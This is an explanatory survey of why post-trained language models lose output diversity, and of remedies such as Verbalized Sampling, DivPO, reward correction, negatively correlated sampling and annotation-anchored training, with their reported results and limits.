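In *Does Style Matter?*, a post from August 2024, the site's researchers tested how much presentation affects the votes. They added answer length and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry model, so that part of each win could be attributed to style. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down. Voters had therefore rewarded some features of the assistant register directly. But this kind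 of adjustment may also remove credit for completeness.

At least one company has tailored a model to these voters. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 by citing the high rank of an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release.

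Leaderboard pressure could help explain why models have become more alike in their use of lists, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this. It explains less well why their openings and closings have become less alike, unless voters care little about how an answer begins and ends. The site could check this by adding opening and closing phrases to its adjustment. If these phrases have little effect on votes, developers can vary them without lowering their rank.

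## Asking the model for a distribution of answers

Verbalized Sampling, a remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, changes the prompt but not the model's training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program can then draw one of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that an assistant that always tells the same coffee joke can still describe a range of jokes, and that this description recovers much of the base model's variety.

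### The prompt and its variants

A simple version of the prompt is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." The full template also specifies a format that software can read and defines each probability as the estimated chance of that response relative to all possible responses. In the paper's illustration, the model replies with five different jokes, including a "latte love" pun with a probability of 0.18 and the cold-brew joke with 0.07.

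The five probabilities add up to 0.62, so a program that draws one joke has to divide each probability by that total, which gives the pun a 29% chance and the cold-brew joke 11%. The program should make the draw itself, because models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, returned 42 in 78% of attempts. A model asked to pick a joke from the list could easily end up repeating the same one again.

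Zhang and colleagues test three variants. VS-Standard is the prompt above. In VS-CoT (CoT is short for "chain of thought"), the user tells the model to reason step by step before it writes the list. In VS-Multi, the user asks for one batch of answers and then for more batches in the same conversation.

### Why the form of the request should matter

The argument for the method is that a collapsed model gives its most probable reply to every prompt, and that reply depends on what the prompt requests. A request for one joke produces the base model's most probable joke. A request for five jokes produces one particular list, and a program that picks from it uniformly at random gives each joke a 20% chance. A request for a distribution also produces one particular list, but it includes a probability for each joke, which the program can use to weight its choice.

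In their proof, Zhang and colleagues assume total collapse, meaning that the model always gives the same reply to a given prompt. All the randomness then comes from the program's draw, so a user sees each joke with the probability the model assigned to it. If those probabilities match the base model's, the draws reproduce the base model's distribution.

The proof shows that a suitable reply would work, but it assumes that the model can state its base model's probabilities accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that small errors do limited damage. If every stated probability is within some margin of the true one, the chance of seeing each answer is within that margin too.

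The list must also contain every answer the base model could give, which is possible for the fifty US states but not for jokes. If a base model can write a great many coffee jokes, it is unlikely to give any one pun an 18% chance. The illustration also leaves out the mugging joke. If the theory is right that this is the base model's most likely joke, an accurate list should put it first.

Even accurate probabilities would not make the output more varied than a plain list. If a base model tells four jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time, two draws at those rates match 30% of the time, compared with 25% if the jokes are picked evenly from a list. Using the probabilities makes the draws more realistic but less varied. If asking for probabilities produces more variety than asking for a list, the proof can't explain why. Perhaps a model lists less obvious answers when it also has to rate how likely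 each one is.

### How much the probabilities add

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each, using models that included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30 answers per prompt, in lists of five, and kept them all, whatever their stated probabilities. They measured diversity with embeddings, as in their Tulu 3 test, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score quality.

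| | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | VS-Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories: diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Diversity roughly doubled on poems and jokes, but most of the improvement came from asking for a list. A plain list without probabilities produced 89% of the gain on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories. Asking for probabilities as well added 4 to 5 points on each task. Two of the nine models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote slightly more varied poems with the plain list.

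When a model writes a list of jokes, the earlier jokes are in its context, and repeating one would not satisfy the request. This gives a list an advantage over separate requests, where the model has no access to the jokes it wrote before.

The same pattern appeared on questions with at least 20 valid answers, such as "Name a US state". A hundred separate answers covered 10% of the valid ones on average, compared with 64% for plain lists and 67% for VS-Standard.

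Asking for probabilities made more of a difference in people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues asked raters how different pairs of answers were, on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with separate requests, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with VS-Standard, so the list again accounted for nearly all of the increase. The averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06 for stories, and 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 for poems, so the probabilities accounted for most of the increase in both. However, each task used a single model and only 30 pairs per method.

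Average quality fell by about 1 point on poems and jokes and 3 on stories. Some models lost much more, including Llama 3.1 70B, which fell by 6 to 8 points on all three tasks, and GPT-4.1, which fell by 5 on poems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 9 points on poems, but it was the judge. VS-CoT and VS-Multi raised average quality on poems to 64.7 and 66.4, but both scored below ordinary requests on stories and jokes. The method did little harm elsewhere. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.2% to 97.5%, and accuracy on factual questions rose from 31% to 33%.

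Zhang and colleagues report an "emergent trend" in which larger models benefit more. They compare GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with their smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and find that the larger models' diversity gains are 1.5 to 2 times as large. That comparison covers only poems. With VS-CoT, both larger models gained more than twice as much as the smaller ones. With VS-Standard, only the Gemini pair shows the trend, since GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 points and GPT-4.1 mini gained 6.4. On stories and jokes, both larger models gained slightly less than their smaller versions with VS-Standard. The claim that the method will keep getting better as models improve therefore has weak support.

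Zhang and colleagues usually ask for five answers per request, because longer lists increase diversity further but lower quality. A user who needs 30 story ideas pays for 30 either way and makes six requests instead of 30, but a user who wants one joke has to wait and pay for five.

### Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

The main evidence that models can give their base model's distribution comes from a test using US states. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to list every state with its probability. They averaged the replies over 10 trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list, which treats all states equally. Asking for a state in separate requests gave a divergence of about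 15 or 16, because the models kept naming the same few states and KL divergence heavily penalizes missing answers.

This is a clear improvement over the plain list, but word counts are a poor substitute for a base model's answers. New York comes first in the counts and Washington third, presumably because many mentions refer to the cities or the president. A base model completing "One US state is" might name quite different states most often. The stated probabilities could also come from general knowledge of which states are prominent rather than from the base model's distribution. A better test would use an open-weight model whose base version is public and compare the assistant's stated probabilities with the base version's answers to the same question.

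The probabilities look less reliable when the model lists only a few states. An example in Zhang and colleagues' ICLR submission gives Alaska a probability of 0.17 and South Dakota 0.11, even though South Dakota is the least-mentioned state in the RedPajama counts.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including percentage, confidence and perplexity. All of them increased diversity on poems, and none was clearly best overall, which suggests that the exact definition matters little. It would probably matter more if the method depended on accurate probabilities. The request for a number may instead work mainly as a hint to consider less likely answers. Results from a related method, asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold, fit this explanation. Lower thresholds generally produced more varied writing, which requires only that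 the model have a rough idea of which answers are unusual.

The probabilities did affect the choice of answer in one experiment, where models played a person being asked to donate to a charity. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. The gap was 0.39 with ordinary requests and 0.29 with plain lists. It was 0.25 when a program chose among five replies by their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when the program ignored the probabilities and the model decided how many replies to list. Because the last two versions also differ in whether the number of replies was fixed, they don't isolate the effect of the probabilities, but the results give no sign that following them helped.

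Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose among options at given rates, such as 70% and 30%. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The model's choices were off by 0.52 on average. When it described the distribution instead, the error was 0.03, whether it gave probabilities or a list of examples. But the prompt had already given the rates, so the model only had to repeat them.

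Their test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, because the prompt did not contain the answer. Asking GPT-4o to play 100 different people and counting the replies gave an error of 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of opinion cut the error to 0.22, which means about a fifth of the answers were still assigned to the wrong options. Verbalized Sampling performed about as well.

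Neither method is always better. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares stated probabilities with frequencies over 10 repeated answers. The frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1 mini but more overconfident for GPT-5.4 nano. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews work in which asking for a full distribution improved calibration on several question sets but worsened it for one model on olympiad mathematics. These studies measure whether a model's probabilities fit the facts or public opinion. Verbalized Sampling needs them to match the base model's probabilities, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

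### Independent tests and rival methods

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all possible answers worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78%. Most of that gap seems to come from where the instructions were placed. The original prompt puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the plain request covered only 76% when placed there. With the instructions in the user's message, also asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 93% to 87% but raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92% to 94%. Asking for probabilities may therefore add nothing on questions with short answers.

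Tuned models also lack much of their base models' variety when asked for several answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares ways of asking for stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models remained much less varied than their base models both when they brainstormed ideas first and when they wrote several stories together and were told to make them different. Larger tuned models were mostly less varied than smaller ones.

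Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained a separate model to write a short note, specific to each request, about how to approach the task creatively. The assistant receives the note along with the request, and its parameters stay the same. They trained the note-writer on the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and then used it with four commercial models. The number of distinct answers rose by a factor of 4.5 to 10, and quality rose slightly. Unlike Verbalized Sampling, this method requires training a model first, but afterwards the assistant doesn't have to write five answers to supply one.

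Decoding methods, such as raising the temperature, change how software picks each token from the model's predictions. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the leading one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that such rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

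This is partly because a model can favour one answer very strongly. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's preferred option was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and a temperature near 17 would turn longer text into gibberish. More moderate temperatures can still help when combined with other methods. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments at 0.7, which itself makes repeated answers more alike, but they also tried values up to 1.4 on poems. Verbalized Sampling balanced diversity and quality better than the other prompts throughout.

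*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) edits a finished model's parameters, restoring some layers to their values before post-training. Combining this with Verbalized Sampling gave further gains on open-ended questions, which suggests that the prompt alone does not recover every answer the base model could produce.

### Why a working remedy does not identify the cause

Zhang and colleagues present Verbalized Sampling as a consequence of their theory, but their proof starts from a model that has already collapsed and never uses alpha, the weight of typicality in the ratings. If a developer had deliberately caused the collapse by fine-tuning a model on thousands of copies of the mugging joke, asking for five different jokes would probably still produce some others, as long as the model could still write them. The same is true if the collapse came from a small accidental difference in reward or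 from the rich-get-richer loop.

The gap between describing and choosing also appears without any training on comparisons. Jang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, whose developer says it made the assistant version with supervised fine-tuning alone. When they asked each version to make choices at given rates, the average error was 0.20 for the base version and 0.45 for the assistant. Ratings could still have influenced the fine-tuning examples, but preference optimization was not necessary for the failure.

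The method's success shows that collapsed models can often still produce answers they rarely give by default. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found that brief retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost. Any theory of collapse has to allow for these remaining abilities.

Changing the temperature would test the typicality account more specifically. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. For one-token answers of equal quality, a temperature equal to gamma would therefore exactly cancel the sharpening the theory describes and restore the base model's proportions. A researcher with an open-weight model could check whether a single temperature restores them across many questions with one-word answers. If each question needed a different temperature, or if the answers ranked differently than in the base model, sharpening could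 not be the whole explanation.

### More varied assistants can still be alike

In a blog post about Verbalized Sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke when asked for one about coffee. The method would make each model's answers more varied, but whether it would also make the models' answers differ from one another depends on their base models.

In the earlier example, two companies' base models had identical distributions over the four jokes, and their assistants' answers matched 77% of the time. If Verbalized Sampling recovered the base distributions perfectly, two answers would match 30% of the time, whether they came from the same assistant or different ones. Users of the two assistants would hear the same joke less often, but they couldn't tell from the jokes which assistant they were using.

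If the base models differ, the method can even make the assistants more alike. When the two most common jokes were swapped in the second base model, sharpening made a different joke dominant in each assistant, and their answers matched only 22% of the time. Recovering the base distributions would raise that to 29% by removing this difference, which was an accident of training and the only thing that distinguished the assistants.

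Real lists contain only a few of the possible answers, so two models could still list different ones. Some evidence suggests that their lists overlap. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) examines six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were still among the 30 most common words in each of the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The paper's remedy, adjusting a model's parameters, cut the share of each model's ten most common words by about 10 percentage points. But a model can use its most common words less often without its output becoming less like that of other models.

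Albalak and colleagues similarly distinguish between how much a model's answers differ from one another and how far they move from a reference set of ordinary answers. Greater variety around the same centre would not give an assistant a character of its own.

More varied content does not remove the assistant register either. In the donation experiment, Verbalized Sampling made what the simulated people said more varied, but did not bring their language closer to that of real people. Zhang and colleagues measured reading difficulty as a school grade. The human participants wrote at grade 3.6, and the models at 5.1 with ordinary requests and 5.2 to 5.4 with Verbalized Sampling.

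Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from several companies, so one could use the outputs to study how Verbalized Sampling changes the differences between models. One would measure the distance between two models' answers and the distance between each model's own answers, first for ordinary requests and then for Verbalized Sampling. If both distances grew by about the same amount, the assistants' answers would be more varied, but the assistants would be no easier to tell apart.

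## Changing the ratings or the training objective

Verbalized Sampling leaves the trained model unchanged, so an ordinary request for a coffee joke still gets the usual one. A developer who wants varied answers by default has to change the training. Changing the ratings and rewards addresses premises 1 and 2, that raters favour familiar text and that learned rewards carry this preference. Changing the training objective addresses premise 3, the amplification. Neither directly addresses premises 4 and 5, which concern the resemblance between different companies' models.

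### Correcting the reward

In Zhang and colleagues' account of typicality bias, an answer's score includes an unwanted term, alpha times the logarithm of its base probability. The most direct remedy is to subtract an estimate of that term:

corrected score = score − *a* × log(base probability)

Here *a* is the developer's estimate of alpha. The exponent in the end-point formula becomes

gamma = 1 + (alpha − *a*) / beta

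With a perfect estimate, gamma is 1 and typicality no longer sharpens the distribution. If the estimate is too high by more than beta, gamma turns negative and the base model's rarest answers become the most common. With beta at 0.1, an error of just over 0.1 would cause this, and the standard error of the HelpSteer estimate alone was 0.07. In the version that averages likelihood over tokens, the error would have to exceed 2 for 20-token jokes.

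The correction also favours improbable text regardless of why it is improbable. Suppose an ordinary joke has an average log-likelihood of −2 per token and some gibberish has −8. With *a* at 0.57, the correction raises the gibberish's score by 3.4 points relative to the joke's. That does no harm if the reward model already scores gibberish much lower, but Xiao and colleagues found that their reward model didn't reliably do this. A developer could apply the correction only to answers above a likelihood cut-off, as Xiao and colleagues did with their entropy bonus.

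A more common problem would be the loss of clarity. If two answers are one standard deviation apart in likelihood, the more likely one has a lead of 0.35 points on the HelpSteer estimate. If half of that lead reflects real clarity, subtracting all of it takes 0.18 points too many from the clearer answer. With beta at 0.1, training would then make that answer nearly six times too rare relative to the other. To avoid this, a developer would need to estimate alpha from answers that are equally clear. No one appears to have published such an estimate or a test of the correction itself.

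Calibrating the reward model is a more cautious change. A reward model is calibrated if the win rates it implies match how often people choose each answer. Suppose people pick the more familiar of two jokes 57% of the time, but the reward model puts this at 75%. With beta at 0.1, training would multiply the familiar joke's odds by about 59,000. Calibration would reduce that to about 17. Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models often exaggerate preferences like this. Their method of rewriting an answer to change one trait could also supply training pairs for correcting the exaggeration. But even a perfectly calibrated reward model would reproduce any bias the raters have.

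Recruiting different raters could change that bias, if people differ in how much they like the familiar. Adding comedy writers to a pool of contractors might lower the preference for the mugging joke from 57% to 50%. Training would then leave the joke's share unchanged. The assistant still wouldn't serve both groups, because a single reward averages their tastes. Karouzos and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that one reward function can't represent diverse preferences.

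### Answers that raters never see

Even an ideal group of raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. The record will show a preference for one of those two, but not that the person wanted a mamey.

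Preference data has this problem because the candidates usually come from a language model. Suppose a model produces the mugging joke 87% of the time, and a developer shows raters four of its samples at once. In 57% of the sets, all four will be the mugging joke, so the choice carries no information. A joke that the model produces once in 12,500 requests would appear in only about one set in 3,000. The reward model could still score it by generalizing from other jokes, but raters who would have loved it would almost never get to choose it.

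Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied this problem with values instead of jokes. They wrote 60 prompts on everyday matters such as travel and writing help. For each prompt, they prepared two answers that reflected opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival (an emphasis on security) against self-expression. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among the three prepared answers and a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

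People's choices centred on the balanced answers but varied widely, and every country had a substantial share of people on each side of both dimensions. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English nearly all of the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers report that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences, counting a person as matched if their average on both dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model's. This measure is rough because it compares averages over many prompts, but it shows a consistent lean. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted the other way in Hindi.

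Sampling four answers from one model produced at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts on average, and at least one survival answer for 30%. Raising the temperature did not consistently help. The researchers therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They prompt one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The technique resembles Verbalized Sampling, but the varied answers go to raters instead of users.

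To test whether this helps training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 unusually varied raters. They compared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama alone, which was prompted for variety. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred one of the four values, and they trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on its choices, using SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. Models trained on either set of independent samples, even the one from 21 models, beat their original versions at expressing the chosen value only about as often as chance. Models trained on the negatively correlated answers won roughly 70 to 90% of the time.

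The experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well, because the judge stayed the same. Real raters are less consistent than a judge with a single value, so the gains with people would probably be smaller. Success also meant moving a model toward one value, which isn't the same as making its responses more varied. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training had a similar aim, and the resulting models nearly always took one side.

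The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer from Llama. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the answers.

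Community Alignment gives unusual answers a chance to be chosen, but it doesn't remove typicality bias, since a rater who sees an unusual answer can still prefer the usual one. Its prompts with many raters could also help measure the bias. A researcher could compute each candidate answer's likelihood under a base model and check how much the preference for likelier answers varies between raters. That would show whether changing the mix of raters is worth trying.

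### Pairing rare good answers with common poor ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model but changes which answers become training pairs. When developers build DPO pairs with a reward model, they commonly use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Its method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred one and the least unusual of the poor answers as the rejected one.

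Suppose a model writes six answers to a request for a coffee joke:

| Answer | Reward score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging joke | 9.0 | 30% |
| "Latte love" pun | 8.6 | 6% |
| Cold-brew joke | 8.1 | 1% |
| Rambling anecdote | 5.5 | 3% |
| Pun followed by an explanation of the pun | 3.2 | 12% |
| Garbled joke | 2.0 | 0.5% |

The developer sets a threshold called rho as a percentage of the range of scores. The range here is 7 points, so a rho of 30% is 2.1 points. The first three answers count as good because they are within 2.1 points of the top score, and the last two count as poor because they are within 2.1 points of the bottom. If the developer measures unusualness by the model's own probability, the cold-brew joke becomes the preferred answer and the explained pun becomes the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would have paired the mugging joke with the garbled one.

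Training then uses the normal DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(beta × (log(new / old probability of preferred) − log(new / old probability of rejected)))

The function σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), which the Bradley-Terry model also uses to turn score gaps into win rates. At the start, new and old probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the cold-brew joke and halves that of the explained pun, the loss with beta at 0.1 falls to 0.63. The mugging joke isn't in the pair, so its probability falls only indirectly, as other answers become more likely. Typicality bias in the reward now matters less, because it can affect which jokes clear the threshold, but the rarest of those jokes is then preferred.

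Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers drew 10,000 answers and counted the distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid answers. Averaged across the three attributes, this share was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. Both training methods were used in the versions that generate fresh answers during training. The "45.6% more diverse" in the abstract is the difference between DivPO and DPO in percentage points. DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's.

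This task especially favours DivPO. Every valid answer had the same reward, so the researchers drew both preferred and rejected answers from the valid ones. Training therefore directly made common answers less likely, even though they were valid.

The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With rho at 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model used 58 different words, none more than five times, at the same average reward.

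DivPO's gain in diversity over DPO was smaller in stories than in keyword lists. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama write a one-paragraph story from each model's keywords. The stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's with rho at 30%, and 30% more with rho at 50%. The average reward fell by about 2% and 7%, respectively. Because the original Llama wrote the stories, these results don't show how a DivPO model would write one itself.

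Counting distinct words is also a weak test of variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories can become more varied in wording while becoming much more alike in meaning. The reward model that measured quality had helped choose the training pairs, so any difference between its scores and readers' judgments would go unnoticed.

### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

The KL penalty combines two quantities that a developer may want to control separately:

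KL divergence = average surprise of the new model's answers under the starting model − entropy of the new model

The first part keeps the model close to familiar, sensible text. The second keeps its answers spread out. Standard training multiplies both by beta. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which also has a DPO-style version. With a *closeness weight* on the first part and an *entropy weight* on the second, training should end at

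new probability ∝ (old probability)^(closeness weight / entropy weight) × exp(score / entropy weight)

If both weights equal beta, this is the standard formula. Raising the entropy weight flattens the whole distribution. Slocum and colleagues compare this to raising the temperature for complete answers instead of single tokens. Raising the temperature token by token can make a sentence go wrong halfway through, whereas this method adjusts the probabilities of whole answers.

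In the coffee-and-tea example, where 70% of raters prefer coffee, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the share of coffee suggestions from over 99% to 84%. With a weight of 1, the model would suggest coffee 70% of the time, matching the raters, much as it would under Xiao and colleagues' preference matching. Slocum and colleagues found that a setting between the standard one and full matching worked best.

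The same formula shows how much the entropy weight would have to rise to cancel typicality bias. If the starting model is the base model, typicality adds alpha to the closeness weight, so an entropy weight equal to their sum brings the exponent back to 1. For 20-token jokes, with the HelpSteer estimate of alpha and a closeness weight of 0.1, the entropy weight would have to rise only from 0.1 to about 0.13. But a higher entropy weight also reduces the effect of real quality. A joke that is one point better would become about 2,400 times as frequent relative to its rival, compared with 22,000 times before. This reduction matters little, since either figure nearly eliminates the worse joke. If alpha applied to the whole answer, the entropy weight would have to rise to 0.67, and the better joke would gain by a factor of only 4.4, so the model would produce many more bad jokes.

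### Rewarding answers that differ

A developer can also include variety in the reward, but the effect depends on how the reward combines quality with distinctness. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 1, and the mugging joke gets 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for distinctness, a rare good joke gets 0.8 and 0.9, and gibberish gets 0.05 and 1. Adding the scores gives gibberish 1.05, more than the mugging joke's 1.0. Multiplying them gives the rare joke 0.72, the mugging joke 0.09 and gibberish 0.05.

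*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, a reinforcement learning method that optimizes quality and diversity together, using answers the model has just produced. The paper reports that Darling preserved diversity in models of several families and sizes, on tasks with and without checkable answers. For creative writing, Chung and colleagues (2025) add a deviation term to the DPO objective, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026). Deviation is how far an answer differs from other answers to the same prompt, so a pair whose preferred answer is unusual can count for more in training, whereas DivPO changes which pairs are chosen.

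Inverse probability scaling, the 2026 method that divides an answer's reward by its current probability, is meant to produce the same result by cancelling the advantage of common answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates that advantage with a grid that has two equally rewarded end points, one with 35 routes to it and the other with only 7. Ordinary training found both early on but ended up at the first almost every time. With the scaling, the model kept visiting both. Similarly, a joke that works in many wordings might crowd out an equally good one that works in only a few.

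The method estimates the probability of each result by counting. The model writes a group of answers, typically 16 in the best setting, and the program divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same result. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 4B with three kinds of puzzle that have many valid solutions. The trained model found 43.9% of the valid solutions to problems about cause and effect, compared with 16.0% for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to its group. The figures were 90.0% and 31.6% for reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and 60.7% and 9.5% for logical expressions. A small chemistry model also found 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules in one test, compared with 418 for an established method.

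These are large gains, but the method doesn't transfer easily to jokes. Puzzle solutions can be checked for an exact match, but 16 jokes may all be worded differently even when some are the same joke. Each would then count as one-sixteenth of the group, so the program would scale every reward equally and the method would have no effect. A developer would first need software that recognizes when two wordings are the same joke. Group size also matters, since recovery on the cause-and-effect problems was only 17.6% with groups of four, barely above GRPO.

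Preference scores are also difficult to use with this method, which makes an answer's frequency proportional to its reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 10 points to scores of 2 and 1 leaves the raters' predicted choices unchanged, but it changes the reward ratio from 2 to 1 to 12 to 11. The developer would first have to convert the scores to positive rewards in some principled way.

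Distribution matching avoids the second problem by using an exponential to convert rewards into target shares. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives each answer in a group a target share proportional to exp(reward / temperature), calculates the model's own shares from the average log-likelihood per token, and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two. Suppose a group contains a famous joke with an average log-likelihood of −0.35 and an equally rewarded new joke with −2. The targets are 50% each, but the model's shares are 84% and 16%, so training would lower the famous joke's likelihood relative to the new one's. This works directly against typicality bias as measured by the HelpSteer regression.

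The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on optimization problems, such as finding a short route through several cities, and have not tried this method on jokes or stories. They measured how close the solutions came to a good reference solution. The score on text problems was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. A separate model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The researchers take better solutions as a sign that the model explored more widely, which is plausible, but solution quality doesn't measure how varied the answers are. They also report that their model had *lower* entropy than the GRPO model, which they interpret as confident, structured reasoning.

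### Protecting variety during fine-tuning

Since much of the loss of variety happens during SFT, a better preference objective may come too late. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes annotation-anchored training, which starts during pretraining. Another language model adds short tags to the training documents, describing such things as topic, setting and characters. The base model learns to write the tags before the text, and so learns how much they vary across a huge collection of documents.

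Each SFT example consists of a prompt, the tags for the answer, and the answer. The developer excludes the tags from the loss, so during SFT the model learns how to write an answer that fits given tags, but not which tags to choose. When a user asks for a story, the model first produces tags and then a story that matches them, and the software shows only the story. In one sample, the tags specified Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, and the story used his name. The ordinary SFT model began a story about a young girl named Alice.

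The researchers trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters and had a language model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes. They measured variety by the average entropy of the labels:

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 3.7-fold |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 2.3-fold |
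| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 6.5-fold |

The reported sixfold improvement is for the largest model, and smaller models improved less. At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same, 62.3% compared with 62.4%. When the researchers limited the fine-tuning stories to a few topics or kinds of character, the output of ordinary SFT models narrowed too, while that of the anchored models changed much less.

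The method requires a developer to annotate the base model's training data. When the 1-billion-parameter version started from an ordinary base model, it reached only 7.06, not far above ordinary SFT. The experiments also stopped after SFT, and preference optimization might still narrow the choice of tags or make the stories within each tag more alike. Because the tags describe content, the model still learns its tone from the SFT examples, so it could set its stories in many more places and still tell them all in the assistant register.

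*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also begins with the base model. Its method, DIVLM, trains that model further on creative writing before applying reinforcement learning, on the reasoning that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. This could widen the range of tone as well as content if the writing is varied enough.

### How the methods compare

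The table sets out the published results of five of these methods. The gains aren't comparable across rows, because each paper measured variety differently.

| Method | What it changes | Tested on | Gain in variety | Cost in quality | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated sampling | The answers raters compare | Everyday requests involving values | Sets with a traditional answer: 15% to 60% | The tests scored values, not quality | 70 billion |
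| DivPO | The choice of training pairs | Personas, keywords, short stories | 75% more distinct words in keyword lists than DPO, 15% more in stories | Reward 6% lower for keywords, 2% for stories | 8 billion |
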